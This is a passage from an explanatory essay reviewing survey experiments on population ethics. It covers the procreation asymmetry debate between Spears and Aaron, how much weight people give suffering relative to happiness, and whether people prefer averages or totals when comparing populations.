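Aaron also objects that the instruction covers what will happen but not what the parents *believe* will happen. Suppose a doctor is convinced that a medicine will cure her patient. Many people would say she has a reason to give it, even if it will in fact do nothing. Similarly, participants might think the couple have a reason to have a child who they expect will delight the family, even if the family will end up no happier. It seems unlikely that many participants reasoned this way, because they would have to assume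 the couple were mistaken, which the story never mentions. But a researcher could rule this out with a few extra words.

His next objection is that the undecided couple probably have worries, for instance that the child will be seriously ill, or so unhappy that caring for her will exhaust the rest of the family. News that she will be very happy removes those worries. Similarly, a house-buyer who learns that the roof is sound will count this in the house's favour, although a sound roof is no reason to want a house in the first place. With only three answers to choose from, a participant who thinks of the child's happiness this way will most likely tick "in favour".

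Aaron distinguishes this from a case in which the bad things remain but matter less. Every life contains some pain, so if pain counts against creating a life and joy counts for nothing, there seems to be a reason against having any child. Frick and other defenders of the asymmetry avoid this conclusion by saying that joy can weaken the reasons against creating someone without being a reason to create them. Aaron compares joy to a shock absorber, which softens a jolt but doesn't push the car forward. On this view, the couple's worry that a third child would leave them less time for the other two might carry less weight if the child's life would be joyful. Someone who holds this form of the strict asymmetry could also tick "in favour", and Spears would count them as rejecting the asymmetry.

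The rising line in the ladder study somewhat weakens both explanations. A life at step 7 is already fairly good, so the news should settle the couple's worst fears, yet more people counted a life at step 9 as a reason to have the child. This doesn't rule out either explanation, since a life at step 7 may still contain illness or grief that a life at step 9 would lack or make up for. Stronger evidence comes from experiments by Caviola and colleagues, which involved no undecided parents to reassure. Participants still rated adding a blissful person well above adding a neutral one. However, they were judging which world is better, while Aaron and Spears disagree about reasons for having a child.

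Finally, Aaron notes that some participants may have had religious reasons for favouring children, which philosophers usually set aside when they discuss the asymmetry. McMahan (2024), in *Thou Shalt Not Create; But If Thou Dost, Thou Shalt Kill?*, similarly qualifies his claim, attributing the asymmetry to most people, "or at least most secular people in the West". Religion might well raise overall support for having the child, but it is less clear why it would make a life at step 9 count more often than a life at step 7, since a duty to have children would presumably apply to both.

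### Spears's reply

Spears responded mainly with a general challenge rather than answering each objection. Philosophers appeal to the asymmetry as an intuition, something people feel before they have a theory, and he asked whether it is an intuition at all if detecting it takes this much philosophical care. He also conceded that his paper almost certainly does not contain the true share of people who find the asymmetry plausible, and said he would welcome experiments on Aaron's hypotheses.

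This objection works better against some of Aaron's points than others. The idea of joy as a shock absorber does look theoretical, and few participants can have had it in mind. But it is ordinary to be relieved that a child will be healthy and happy, or to look forward to her company. A survey has to separate such thoughts from the one it is meant to measure.

Spears also argued that it hardly matters whether a quarter, a half or three-quarters of people find the asymmetry intuitive, because support would be partial and malleable in any case. He thinks such a "squishy" intuition can't compete with principles supported by independent arguments. That may be right as philosophy, but it is a retreat from the claim that few people support the asymmetry. The opposite view, that a child's happiness is a moral reason to have the child, also looks just as malleable if a change of format can reduce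 support for it from nearly 80% to about 50%. Spears does not mention that drop in his reply. Aaron brought no new data and did not discuss the findings on reflection.

### A question that would meet the objections

A researcher could deal with most of Aaron's points by changing the story. For example:

> A couple are deciding whether to have a third child. They know that they, their two children and everyone else alive will be exactly as well off either way. Having the child would not lead them to neglect any duty. The child would never be ill, in pain or unhappy. The couple now learn that the child's life would be full of joy. Does the child's joy, by itself, give them even a slight moral reason to have the child?

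Participants could answer that the child's future happiness is a reason to have the child, that it only removes an objection to having the child, that it matters to the couple but not morally, that it is a reason against having the child, or that they don't know. The phrase "by itself" serves the same purpose as "just because" in Frick's definition of the asymmetry.

Aaron doubts that extra answers would be enough, because people may sense that there is more reason overall to have the child without knowing where that reason comes from. Comparing two groups would avoid this problem, since participants wouldn't have to explain their judgments. A second group could read the same story, except that the child's life would also contain no joy. In both stories, the couple have nothing left to worry about, and there is no suffering for joy to make up for. If more people see a reason to have the joyful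 child, the joy itself is the most likely explanation.

Participants could also judge a case about someone who already exists. Aaron (2022) observes in a separate article that many people see a moral reason to turn an existing person's neutral life into a happy one. Participants who deny even that probably have a narrow idea of what counts as moral, which might explain some of the "irrelevant" answers in the ladder study. Much better evidence for the asymmetry would come from participants who see a moral reason to make the existing person happy but none to create the joyful child. A question about religion would address Aaron's last point.

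These details make the story stranger. Aaron himself thinks it would be extremely odd for parents to foresee that a new child will leave everybody's well-being unchanged, and participants who can't believe it may go back to picturing an ordinary family.

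## Do people give suffering more weight than happiness?

Spears mostly asked whether a child's happiness and misery count at all. Caviola and colleagues also asked how many happy people a world needs for each unhappy one for its existence to be better than its non-existence. Average answers in three experiments (Studies 1a, 1b and 1c) ranged from about 1.6 to 4.5, so people seem to give suffering more weight than happiness. But more than a third of participants in the most careful experiment weighed the two equally, and the wording of the question may explain some or all of the difference.

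### Pain, pleasure and a red button

Psychologists had reason to expect such a result, because bad events tend to affect people more strongly than good ones, a tendency they call negativity bias. Losing money affects people more than winning it, and criticism affects them more than praise, according to Baumeister, Vohs and colleagues (2001) in *Bad Is Stronger Than Good*. They add that many good events can still make up for one bad one. Caviola and colleagues suggest that the bias evolved because failing to avoid a danger could kill our ancestors, while missing out on something good rarely did them as much harm.

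Most of this research is about how events affect people, and someone can feel criticism more keenly than praise without believing that suffering has greater moral weight. Rozin and Royzman (2001), in *Negativity Bias, Negativity Dominance, and Contagion*, came closer to the moral question with an informal test on 14 college students. The students imagined a button that would give one person a minute of intense pain. In one version, it would also give another person ten minutes of similarly intense pleasure. In the other, it would give ten people a minute of pleasure each. All 14 students refused to press it. Rozin and Royzman then asked how far the ten would have to rise to change their minds. The lowest answer in the first version was 800 minutes. In the second, all but one student said no number of people would be enough.

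Caviola and colleagues treat the 800-to-1 ratio as evidence about what people are willing to do, not about which outcomes they value, because the students were deciding whether to hurt someone who had not agreed to it. Many people would refuse to do that for any benefit to others. As in the footbridge case, they could refuse and still think the outcome with the pain and all the pleasure would be better.

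Their own preliminary studies suggest that this distinction matters. Participants demanded more happiness when they had to say whether they would push a button to create a population than when they only had to evaluate it. In the pilot about creating a new world, with 172 participants, the median answer was 100 happy people for each person who suffers, Vinding reports. The button may not explain the whole difference, because the pilot also asked for a number of people instead of a percentage. In another pilot, with no button, the team asked how many times more extremely happy than extremely unhappy people a world would need. The median answer was 8.5, compared with 3 to 4 when participants gave percentages, although the two questions are mathematically equivalent.

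### Three happy people for each unhappy one

In Study 1a, 474 American participants imagined a world of 1,000 people. Some were extremely happy, with feelings like falling in love, and the rest were extremely unhappy, with feelings like being tortured. Participants filled in the percentages of happy and unhappy people that would make this world "overall positive rather than negative", meaning that its existence would be better than its nonexistence. In a second version, everyone experienced both states, in the same proportion as everyone else, and participants filled in the percentages of time spent in each. Each participant saw only one version.

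Someone who thinks the happiness and suffering are equally intense, and gives them equal weight, should answer just over 50%. The average answer was 75.6% for people and 75.0% for time. An answer of 75% for people means three happy people for each unhappy one, but it also means accepting a world in which 250 people live in torment.

Surprisingly, the two versions gave nearly the same result. Vinding notes that people usually find suffering harder to accept when someone else gets the resulting happiness than when the sufferer does, but participants here apparently made no such distinction.

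The percentage scale hides how much people differ. An answer of 90% means a ratio of 9 to 1, and 99% means 99 to 1. If one participant answers 50% and another 90%, their average is 70%, or about 2.3 to 1, but their own ratios are 1 to 1 and 9 to 1. According to Reinstein, the anonymous economist who evaluated the paper for The Unjournal objected more broadly that an average of different moral positions need not be anyone's actual view.

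Vinding cites a survey of 99 people in which about 45% said no amount of happiness would make them accept even one minute of extreme suffering themselves. Someone who took the same view of whole populations would presumably have answered 100% in Study 1a, but the average and spread of the answers imply that at most a third of participants in the version about people did so.

Participants who were less willing to relive their worst day in order to relive their best one tended to ask for more happiness, but the correlation was tiny (−0.11). Women asked for 78.4% happiness and men for 72.4%, or about 3.6 to 1 and 2.6 to 1. The two later studies found smaller differences between women and men in the same direction, which could be due to chance.

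### More intense, or more important?

A ratio of 3 to 1 has two obvious explanations. People may believe that suffering matters more than an equal amount of happiness. Or they may give equal amounts equal weight, but think that torture is much more intense than falling in love. If torture were three times as intense, a classical utilitarian would think the happiness and suffering cancelled out at exactly 75%.

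In Study 1b, the researchers tried to put happiness and suffering on a common scale, using the same −100 to +100 scale as in Study 2a. Each of 356 participants considered one of four worlds, in which the happy people were either extremely or mildly happy and the unhappy people either extremely or mildly unhappy. The last column of the table gives the break-even point for someone who weighs happiness and suffering equally, assuming a mild feeling is 10 points from neutral.

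| Happy people | Unhappy people | Average answer | Happy people per unhappy person | Break-even point with equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely happy | Extremely unhappy | 72.0% | 2.6 | 50% |
| Mildly happy | Extremely unhappy | 82.0% | 4.5 | 91% |
| Extremely happy | Mildly unhappy | 61.9% | 1.6 | 9% |
| Mildly happy | Mildly unhappy | 64.6% | 1.8 | 50% |

Participants wanted a larger share of happy people when the suffering was extreme and, to a lesser extent, when the happiness was mild. They also wanted a larger share when both feelings were extreme (72.0%) than when both were mild (64.6%). Caviola and colleagues had predicted this last difference from Rozin and Royzman's principle that the badness of bad events grows faster than the goodness of good ones. The evidence for the prediction is borderline, because the difference just misses statistical significance after a correction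 for the number of comparisons.

The two middle rows are a bigger problem, because no single weight fits both. If suffering counts *w* times as much as happiness, a world breaks even when the share of happy people times their happiness equals *w* times the share of unhappy people times their suffering. With mild feelings set at 10, the answer of 61.9% implies that suffering counts about 16 times as much as happiness, while the answer of 82.0% implies that it counts less than half as much. Placing mild feelings closer to neutral, as the researchers' description of level 1 as "very mild" suggests, makes the mismatch worse. Many participants probably didn't multiply numbers of people by intensities. They may have started from the idea that most people should be happy and then adjusted the figure up or down.

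Caviola and colleagues acknowledge that, even on a symmetrical scale, a participant could picture −100 as much further from neutral than +100. The anonymous economist added that nobody had asked participants in this study whether they accepted the scale.

Study 1c dealt with intensity more directly. The researchers told participants that the happy and unhappy experiences were mild and exactly equal in intensity, and that the people in this world agreed. These people would consider an hour of one followed by an hour of the other neutral overall, and positive if the happy part lasted very slightly longer. The researchers excluded the four participants who rejected these assumptions, leaving 278.

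The average answer was still 61.8% happy people, or about 1.6 happy people for every unhappy one. For time within each life, the average was 60.4% happy, or about 1.5 to 1. Afterwards, 83% of participants said they had assumed equal intensity, and the results were the same when the researchers analysed only those people. Caviola and colleagues conclude that people give suffering somewhat more moral weight, in addition to seeing it as more intense.

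The most common answer in Study 1c was 51%, the smallest whole number at which happiness outweighs suffering. In all, 37% of participants answered either 50% or 51%, compared with 19.6% in the mild version of Study 1b. The other participants in Study 1c must have averaged about 67%, or two to one in favor of happiness. So the average of 1.6 to 1 combines a large group who weighed happiness and suffering equally with a larger group who mostly wanted considerably more happiness than suffering.

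Even the answers of 50% or 51% are hard to interpret, because the instructions had come close to giving participants that answer. Rozin and Royzman describe something similar with money. When they asked people for the combined effect of losing $100 and gaining $100, most were surprised by the question and gave the obvious answer, zero. Some participants in Study 1c may likewise have done arithmetic instead of making a moral judgment. But the participants who wanted 60% or 70% did so despite the instructions, which makes inattention to intensity a less convincing explanation of their answers.

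In the version about time, those participants had accepted that people in this world would consider a slight surplus of happiness better than nothing, but they still required a larger surplus before calling those people's lives positive. Caviola and colleagues point out that this isn't a contradiction, since an outsider can apply a stricter standard to a life than the person living it does. Still, it is an odd view for so many people to hold, and they may have understood the question differently.

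Contestabile (2022) argues instead, in *Is There a Predominance of Suffering?*, that because participants gave the same answers about populations and single lives, the asymmetry must reflect how people experience suffering, not how much moral weight they give it. That doesn't follow, because someone who thinks suffering matters more could think so both within a life and across lives. Study 1c is more direct evidence, at least for mild feelings, because it fixed the intensities. The researchers did not repeat this with extreme feelings, which they thought people would find harder to imagine as equal, so we don't know how much of the original 3 to 1 ratio comes from moral weight.

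### What "overall positive" might mean

Bruers thinks the researchers were too quick to conclude that people weigh suffering more heavily than happiness. According to Reinstein's summary of the evaluation, Bruers objects that all three studies asked when a world becomes overall *positive*, a framing that may bias the answers. He suggests also asking what percentages would make it overall *negative*.

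For example, suppose a participant gives happiness and suffering equal weight but wants a clear surplus of one or the other before giving a verdict. She might call a world positive if more than 62% of its people are happy, negative if more than 62% are unhappy, and neither in between. The researchers would record only her threshold for a positive world, so she would appear to give suffering 1.6 times as much weight as happiness.

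The reversed question would distinguish her from a person who does give suffering that weight. He would consider a world negative as soon as fewer than 62% of its people were happy, so he would answer that just over 38% have to be unhappy, while she would answer 62%. People might also fall between these two cases. If the average answer were 50%, people would be undecided about worlds where between 50% and 62% of people are happy. The middle of that range is 56%, which would put the weight on suffering at about 1.3 (56 ÷ 44).

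Study 1b offers some support for Bruers's explanation. When the happy people were extremely happy and the unhappy people only mildly unhappy, even someone who gave suffering several times as much weight as happiness could accept a world in which most people were unhappy. The average participant still asked for a majority of happy people. That would make sense if many participants read "overall positive" as something like "mostly happy". But they can't have considered only which group was larger, because the intensity of the suffering changed their answers substantially. For Bruers's explanation to cover all the results, people who weigh happiness and suffering equally would also have to want a wider margin when both are extreme, which is plausible but untested.

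### One newcomer and a whole world

These results are hard to reconcile with Studies 2a and 2b, in which participants thought that adding one blissful person was about as good as adding one miserable person was bad. Suppose we add 1,000 people to an empty world one at a time, 650 at +100 and 350 at −100. If each happy person improves the world as much as each unhappy person worsens it, the final world should be much better than an empty one, because it has 300 more happy people than unhappy people. But in Study 1b, the average participant preferred such a world to nothing only if at least 72% of its people were happy, and in this one only 65% are.

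Caviola and colleagues suggest that people answer the two questions differently. When people judge the addition of a new person, they consider the change, and adding a happy person is a change for the better. When they judge a whole population, they look at the final state and require a minimum ratio of happiness to suffering. The researchers see no inconsistency in holding both views.

These judgments are consistent if the value of a world is something other than the sum of what each person adds. For example, someone might object to a world in which some people enjoy themselves while others are tortured, even if each additional happy person improves it. But such unfairness can't be the main explanation, because participants required just as much happiness when everyone in the world had the same mixture of happiness and suffering.

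Participants may have read "minimum acceptable" as asking for a pass mark for worlds. A teacher who gives one point for each right answer and takes one away for each wrong answer can still set the pass mark at 75%, so a high pass mark doesn't mean that wrong answers count for more. On this reading, the explanation from Caviola and colleagues becomes very similar to the one from Bruers, who thinks the contradiction may disappear once researchers ask the question both ways. Under either explanation, people could be weighing happiness and suffering equally throughout. The two differ only if participants sincerely think that a world with 65% happy people would be worse than no world at all, and asking the reversed question would show whether they do.

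The conflict may also be smaller than it looks. If we measure from the rating of a neutral newcomer instead of the midpoint of the scale, the unhappy newcomer counted roughly 1.3 times as much as the happy one, not far from the ratio of 1.6 to 1 in Study 1c. However, those newcomers were at the extremes of the scale, where Study 1b found a ratio of 2.6 to 1.

Bruers's explanation seems the better one so far because it needs only one assumption about how people weigh happiness and suffering and also accounts for the odd results in Study 1b. But nobody appears to have published a study that uses the reversed question. *Individual utilities of life satisfaction reveal inequality aversion unrelated to political alignment* (2025), a survey, includes a related question. People imagine rating their life satisfaction at 8 out of 10 and choose between a medical treatment that will certainly leave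 them there and a riskier one that could raise it to 10 or lower it to 6. This compares a gain with an equal loss, but somebody at 6 may still be fairly satisfied, so the answers are weak evidence of how people weigh happiness against suffering.

### When a small difference in weight matters

Two people can agree on what ratio of good to bad would be enough and still disagree about whether the world meets it. *Descriptive Population Ethics and Its Relevance for Cause Prioritization*, an overview of research on these beliefs, distinguishes the ratio a person thinks would be enough from the ratio they expect. Someone who demands three happy people for each unhappy one may still be glad humanity exists if they think the real ratio is ten to one.

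Contestabile applied the results to survey data from around the world, in which people place their own lives on the kind of ladder that Spears used. He treated step 5 as neutral and counted each step below it as suffering and each step above it as happiness. With equal weights, total happiness exceeded total suffering. When he multiplied the suffering by weights ranging from 1.5 at step 4 to 3 at step 0, in line with Studies 1a to 1c, suffering made up 58.6% of the total.

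On his figures, suffering outweighs happiness once it counts about 1.5 times as much. The ratio of 1.6 from Study 1c is barely above that, so a modest framing effect would be enough to reverse the conclusion. The choice of neutral point matters at least as much. MacAskill thinks a life becomes worth living well below the middle of the ladder, perhaps at step 1 or 2, which would remove most of the suffering from the calculation. When people choose a step, they may also already take into account how much worse their bad experiences feel, in which case giving extra weight to the low steps would count it twice.

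## Do people prefer more happy people or happier people?

People want both more happy people and happier people. When they have to choose, the average participant in most of these experiments prefers a few very happy people to a huge number of fairly happy ones. Many participants even preferred a larger miserable population to a smaller one, provided the extra people were slightly less miserable than the rest. But in a British experiment that showed participants the total happiness, most chose the option with the highest total.

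Spears's 2017 paper begins with three studies in which participants chose between a smaller population with a higher average income and a larger one with a lower average income. Participants valued both size and income, and they were more likely to choose a population when Spears made it larger. Someone who was neutral about extra people would have ignored the change. But as Caviola and colleagues point out, income is a poor stand-in for happiness, because we don't know how happy participants imagined people at each income to be. A participant who thinks a slightly lower income makes hardly anyone less happy could choose the larger population and still expect its average happiness to be almost as high.

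Spears also asked about quality of life directly, by having participants rank six populations of either 10 billion people or "many more", all leading bad, good or excellent lives. Participants could rank populations as equal. An averagist would rank the two sizes as equal at each quality of life, while a totalist would prefer more good or excellent lives and fewer bad ones.

| Everyone's life is | Totalist answer | Share who gave it |
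|---|---|---|
| Excellent | The larger population is better | 46% |
| Good | The larger population is better | 35% |
| Bad | The smaller population is better | 69% |

Only 12% of participants were indifferent between populations that differed only in size, so strict averagists were rare. If about 12% were indifferent when the lives were good, then roughly half thought that 10 billion good lives were better than many more good lives. Neither theory supports that view. Some participants mentioned overpopulation in their comments, so some probably doubted that life in the larger population would stay good. Others may have felt that a merely good life isn't quite good enough to be worth adding, which would help explain why more participants preferred the larger population when the lives were excellent.

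Spears concluded that many but not all participants could prefer a larger population of good lives if average well-being fell little or not at all. That is a fair summary, although only a minority showed this preference in the ranking task.

In an unpublished 2015 manuscript described by Caviola and colleagues, the psychologists Starmans and Bloom used a happiness scale from 1 (very sad) to 5 (very happy). The vast majority of participants preferred one person at level 5 to 15 people at level 1. This may not favor averagism over totalism, because very sad people may well have lives below neutral. If level 3 is neutral, the 15 people are each at −2, for a total of −30, and the one person is at +2, so a totalist would also choose the one person. The result looks like strong support for averagism only if we simply add up the levels. The 15 people then have a total of 15 and the one person has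 5, so a totalist should choose the 15.

### Ten times as many people

To separate the two views, Caviola and colleagues first varied the size of a population while keeping its average happiness fixed. In Study 3a, 789 Americans compared pairs of civilizations that would last for millions of years and differed only in size, with the larger always having ten times as many people. Some participants were told that everyone in both civilizations was happy, and others were told that everyone was unhappy. Participants rated which civilization they would prefer to come into existence, from 1 (a strong preference for the smaller) to 7 (a strong preference for the larger), with 4 meaning no preference. All participants then answered the same questions about civilizations in which everyone's life was exactly neutral.

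| Everyone is | 1,000 or 10,000 | 1 million or 10 million | 1 billion or 10 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Happy | 5.12 | 4.33 | 3.71 |
| Neutral | 4.65 | 3.98 | 3.48 |
| Unhappy | 3.04 | 2.56 | 2.32 |

A strict averagist would answer 4 every time. Participants instead preferred more happy people at the two smaller sizes and fewer unhappy people at every size, which is evidence that they care about totals. As the numbers grew, their preference for fewer unhappy people strengthened, but their preference for more happy people weakened, and they slightly preferred one billion happy people to ten billion. Caviola and colleagues call this asymmetric scope sensitivity. As in Study 1a, the cause could be the weight participants gave to suffering or how intense they imagined it to be.

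The neutral ratings make the pattern less dramatic. Neither theory gives any reason to care how many neutral lives there are, so these ratings show how participants feel about size itself. They liked 10,000 better than 1,000 and disliked 10 billion compared with 1 billion. If we use the neutral ratings as the baseline, happiness makes the larger population more attractive at every size, by 0.47, 0.35 and 0.23 points. Unhappiness makes it less attractive, by 1.61, 1.42 and 1.16 points. So the apparent growth in people's aversion to larger unhappy populations could come entirely from a growing dislike of large numbers. (This is a rough calculation, because the neutral ratings combine both groups of participants, and a rating of 2.32 can't fall much further on a scale that stops at 1.)

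After the adjustment, suffering still carries more than three times as much weight as happiness at each size, whereas the same calculation for a single newcomer gave it only about a third more. Caviola and colleagues also found a clear gap when they statistically controlled for participants' neutral ratings.

In *Popular views of population ethics imply a priority on preventing worst-case outcomes*, the Center for Reducing Suffering, which campaigns for the prevention of suffering, extrapolates the trend in the unhappy ratings to astronomically large populations. It thinks it reasonable to expect that the asymmetry would hold at that scale and plausible that it would grow, but acknowledges that it would be good to have studies that test this. The expectation that the asymmetry would hold fits the data reasonably well. Its growth is less certain, since the trend may have more to do with population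 size than with suffering.

### An ideal population of 1.5 million

After the main questions, participants typed in the ideal size for their civilization. The median for a happy civilization was 1.5 million people, though the researchers give the figure as 1 million when discussing their results. Participants didn't necessarily think that humanity should be this small, because the instructions didn't say whether other human populations existed.

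This answer is a little hard to reconcile with the ratings. Half the participants said the ideal population was 1.5 million or fewer, so they would presumably prefer a civilization of 1 million to one of 10 million. Yet the average rating leaned towards 10 million. Perhaps the people who wanted a larger population felt more strongly about it, or perhaps the word "ideal" made participants think of a pleasant place to live.

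The median ideal size for an unhappy civilization was 100. The researchers could not explain why it wasn't zero, but suggested that participants may have wanted humanity to continue for its own sake. A simpler possibility is that the question was about the ideal size of "such a civilization", and a civilization has to have people in it.

Crowding is the obvious explanation for the dislike of very large populations. The researchers tried to rule it out by telling participants that each civilization had several Earth-like planets and no problems with resources, the environment or overpopulation. Afterwards they checked whether participants had assumed this, and excluded 38 people who hadn't. Even so, several of the remaining participants wrote that they worried about overcrowding.

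People who keep picturing a crowded planet will also doubt that its ten billion inhabitants are as happy as the researchers said, so they might choose the smaller civilization even if they are convinced totalists. The rating of 3.71 is therefore weak evidence that people think nine billion additional happy lives would make things worse, and better evidence that they don't find the additional lives very attractive.

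### The same total, divided among fewer people

Study 3b reversed the design by keeping the total fixed and varying the average. One comparison was between 4,000 people at +60 and 6,000 people at +40. Both populations total 240,000, so a totalist would have no preference. On average, the 825 participants preferred the smaller, happier population, answering 2.28 on a scale where 1 is a strong preference for it.

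The researchers gave other participants the same numbers with the signs reversed, so that 4,000 people were at −60 and 6,000 at −40. These participants preferred the larger population, in which each person suffered less, and by about as much (2.34 on a scale flipped to match). The results were nearly the same whether the populations numbered thousands, millions or billions. Many participants got the totals wrong when asked to do the sums, but the pattern was the same among those who got everything right.

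Some philosophers and economists hold another view that, like averagism, favours 4,000 people at +60. They believe a new life adds value only to the extent that its happiness exceeds a threshold, called the critical level. If that level is +20, the 4,000 people count for 40 points each, or 160,000 in total, and the 6,000 count for 20 points each, or 120,000.

However, the same rule wrongly predicts the choice between the unhappy populations. The 4,000 people at −60 are each 80 points below the threshold, for a total of −320,000. The 6,000 at −40 are each 60 points below it, for a total of −360,000. Someone applying the rule would choose the smaller, more miserable population, but participants chose the larger one. They might have combined a critical level with extra concern for intense suffering, but averagism alone explains both choices.

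### How far can the average fall?

In Study 3c, participants had to choose between a better average and a better total, whereas in Studies 3a and 3b they could favour one without giving up the other. The 461 participants said which of two civilizations would be better. In the happy versions, civilization A always contained 1,000 people at +100, a total of 100,000, and civilization B had many more people at a lower level. As before, some participants judged unhappy versions, with 1,000 people at −100 in civilization A. Half of the participants were told to follow their gut reaction and half to reflect.

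In the table, a score below 4 is a preference for the better average, and a score above 4 is a preference for the better total.

| Civilization B | Size of its total compared with A's | Happy: gut reaction | Happy: reflection | Unhappy: gut reaction | Unhappy: reflection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 people at 90 | 90 times | 4.79 | 5.04 | 4.34 | 4.76 |
| 100,000 people at 70 | 70 times | 3.51 | 4.21 | 3.55 | 4.06 |
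| 100,000 people at 50 | 50 times | 2.71 | 3.28 | 3.12 | 3.19 |
| 1 million people at 50 | 500 times | 2.87 | 3.49 | 3.44 | 3.77 |
| 1 billion people at 50 | 500,000 times | 2.91 | 3.55 | 3.80 | 4.22 |

Participants would accept a population of 100,000 happy people with an average happiness of 90 over one of 1,000 blissful people with an average of 100. When the larger population's average fell to 70, participants were, on average, roughly indifferent between the two. When it fell to 50, they preferred the 1,000 blissful people.

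Participants were roughly indifferent on average, but probably few of them were indifferent individually. The standard deviation of the answers about 100,000 people at +70 was about 2.1, and it would have been 2 if participants had spread evenly over all seven answers. So many participants must have clearly preferred one civilization or the other, and their preferences cancelled out in the average.

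Making civilization B ten thousand times larger, from 100,000 people at +50 to a billion, moved the answers by less than a third of a point. The researchers suggest that people require a minimum average happiness, somewhere above 50, and that no number of extra people can make up for a lower average. For unhappy people, the same increase moved the answers by 0.7 points under the gut-reaction instruction and by a full point under reflection. This matches the unequal sensitivity in Study 3a.

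There may be no real threshold, though. People often respond weakly to large numbers. Caviola and colleagues cite a study in which people were willing to pay about as much to help 2,000 birds as to help 200,000. An average of +90 is easy to judge because the scale ends at +100, but a total of 9 million has no maximum to compare it with. Participants who chose 1,000 people over a billion may have believed that no number would be enough, or had little sense of what a billion lives would add.

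These choices resemble the one in Parfit's Repugnant Conclusion. Caviola and colleagues infer that people would also prefer a small population at +100 to an enormous one at +1. That seems likely, because so many participants turned down a billion people at +50. However, nobody in Study 3c judged lives that were barely worth living.

### Adding people to a miserable world

The most surprising results come from Study 3d. Here civilization B contained 1,000 people at the same level as everyone in civilization A, plus another 1,000 whose lives were less extreme. Participants again judged which civilization would be better if only one could exist. Here is how two of the comparisons look under each theory:

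| Civilization | Total | Average |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 people at +100 | 100,000 | 100 |
| 1,000 people at +100 and 1,000 at +10 | 110,000 | 55 |
| 1,000 people at −100 | −100,000 | −100 |
| 1,000 people at −100 and 1,000 at −90 | −190,000 | −95 |

A totalist wants the extra people at +10 because their lives are worth living, but an averagist doesn't, because they nearly halve the average. In the miserable world, a totalist thinks adding people at −90 is terrible because it almost doubles the total suffering. But an averagist has to call the larger population better because the extra people raise the average by five points, even though each of them lives close to the worst suffering imaginable.

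The 482 participants leaned the averagist way on both comparisons. Scores below 4 again favour the better average.

| Level of the extra 1,000 people | Happy: gut reaction | Happy: reflection | Unhappy: gut reaction | Unhappy: reflection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.71 | 3.39 | 2.27 | 2.46 |
| 50 | 3.11 | 3.86 | 2.61 | 2.98 |
| 90 | 4.17 | 4.48 | 3.30 | 3.65 |

Caviola and colleagues compare the result to the Sadistic Conclusion, the claim that adding unhappy people can be better than adding happy ones. Most philosophers think that averagism's implying this claim is a good reason to reject it. Participants didn't endorse the claim itself, since none of them compared adding unhappy people with adding happy people. But they did favour a world with more people in torment over one with fewer, which is still troubling.

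Many participants did not apply either theory strictly. When the extra people were at +10 or −10, 40% of participants gave the most extreme averagist answer and 7% gave the most extreme totalist one. At +90 or −90, the figures were 17% and 16%. The Unjournal's *Evaluation 2 of "Population ethical intuitions"* (2025), by an anonymous economist, interprets the data as showing that ordinary people resist purely arithmetic approaches to the welfare of populations. The mixed answers fit that interpretation, although participants clearly did use the numbers.

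The results for the happy world can be explained without averagism. A strict averagist would reject adding people at +90, because they lower the average to 95, but participants did not. They objected to adding people at +10 and, less strongly, at +50, as would someone who thinks a life has to be fairly good before it is worth adding. That view can't explain the results for the miserable world, because no critical level could make it better to add people at −90. Participants must have been responding to something like the average.

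A dislike of inequality doesn't explain the results either. Everyone in civilization A is equally well off, which might make it more appealing in the happy comparisons, even though the researchers told participants that the two groups in civilization B would never meet. But civilization A is just as equal in the miserable comparisons, where participants preferred civilization B. A reader commenting on *The psychology of population ethics*, Caviola's summary of the research, asked whether the findings might reflect American tolerance of inequality. Caviola replied that people probably have a strong preference for fairness when other things are equal. They may sometimes accept a less equal population because its average or total is better.

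### Why the average comes so naturally

Caviola and colleagues offer three explanations. The first is that an average can be easier to see than a total. In Study 3c, the question stated how happy each person was, so participants only had to compare 100 with 50 to compare the averages, but they had to multiply to compare the totals. This explanation works less well for Study 3d, where the question gave two different happiness levels for civilization B, and participants who wanted the average had to work it out.

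The second explanation is that people tend to think in proportions. In the miserable world of Study 3d, everyone in civilization A is at the very bottom of the scale, but only half of civilization B is.

The third is that people may imagine a single life with the same mixture of experiences, which is easier than comparing two populations. The number of people then no longer matters, and a life that is half agony and half slightly milder agony is better than one spent entirely in the worse agony. Starmans and Bloom found some support for this, since their participants judged the spread of happiness across a group much as they judged its spread across one person's lifetime. Participants in Study 1a also required the same proportion of happiness in a population as in a single life.

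Participants might also have wondered which civilization they would rather be born into. Someone who doesn't know which inhabitant she will be does best by choosing the civilization with the higher average happiness. The wording may have encouraged participants to think this way, because it presented two separate civilizations and never described the extra 1,000 people as an addition. All of these explanations would lead to similar answers, and Caviola and colleagues did not test them against each other.

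### When participants can see the total

A British experiment bears on the first explanation. Allanson and Robson (2024), in *Estimating Public Preferences on Population Health Ethics*, gave 115 adults a budget to divide between two groups of people. The more a group received, the better its members' health, on a scale from 0 (the worst health the participant could imagine) to 100 (the best). In 12 of the 22 rounds, one group did not yet exist, and participants decided whether to bring it into existence. Allanson and Robson then worked out which principle best fitted each participant's choices, allowing for random mistakes.

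By this method, 63.3% of participants maximised total health and 21.5% maximised average health. The largest group, at 39.2%, maximised the total and required no minimum level of health before creating someone. These results are far more totalist than those of the American studies.

One likely reason is that the screen showed participants the total, average and lowest level of health in bold type as they moved the sliders that divided the budget, so they didn't have to multiply anything. If people favour averages partly because totals are hard to work out, displaying both should lead more of them to favour the total, and the comparison suggests that it does. This evidence is only suggestive, because the two experiments also differ in country, subject matter and method. For instance, the British participants were spending a budget and never had to consider lives with a negative score.

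The British sample is also small. The published percentages match a group of 79, not 115, so the 21.5% who maximised the average were 17 people.

Allanson and Robson also estimated that 54.4% of participants had a critical level above zero, meaning that they would not create people whose health would fall below some threshold. The share was 94.1% among average maximisers and 38.0% among total maximisers. Zero on this scale is the worst health imaginable, which many people would consider worse than not being alive. A participant who refuses to create people at a health level of 15 may just think that their lives would not be worth living, and an ordinary totalist who agreed would refuse too. The result therefore doesn't directly support the idea that a life must be fairly good to be worth adding.

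### What thinking harder changed

Caviola and colleagues suspected that people who favour higher average happiness are following a first impression. In Studies 3c and 3d, they told a random half of the participants to answer quickly and "follow your first gut reaction and intuition". They told the other half to "think long and hard about the answer" and not to follow their gut reaction blindly.

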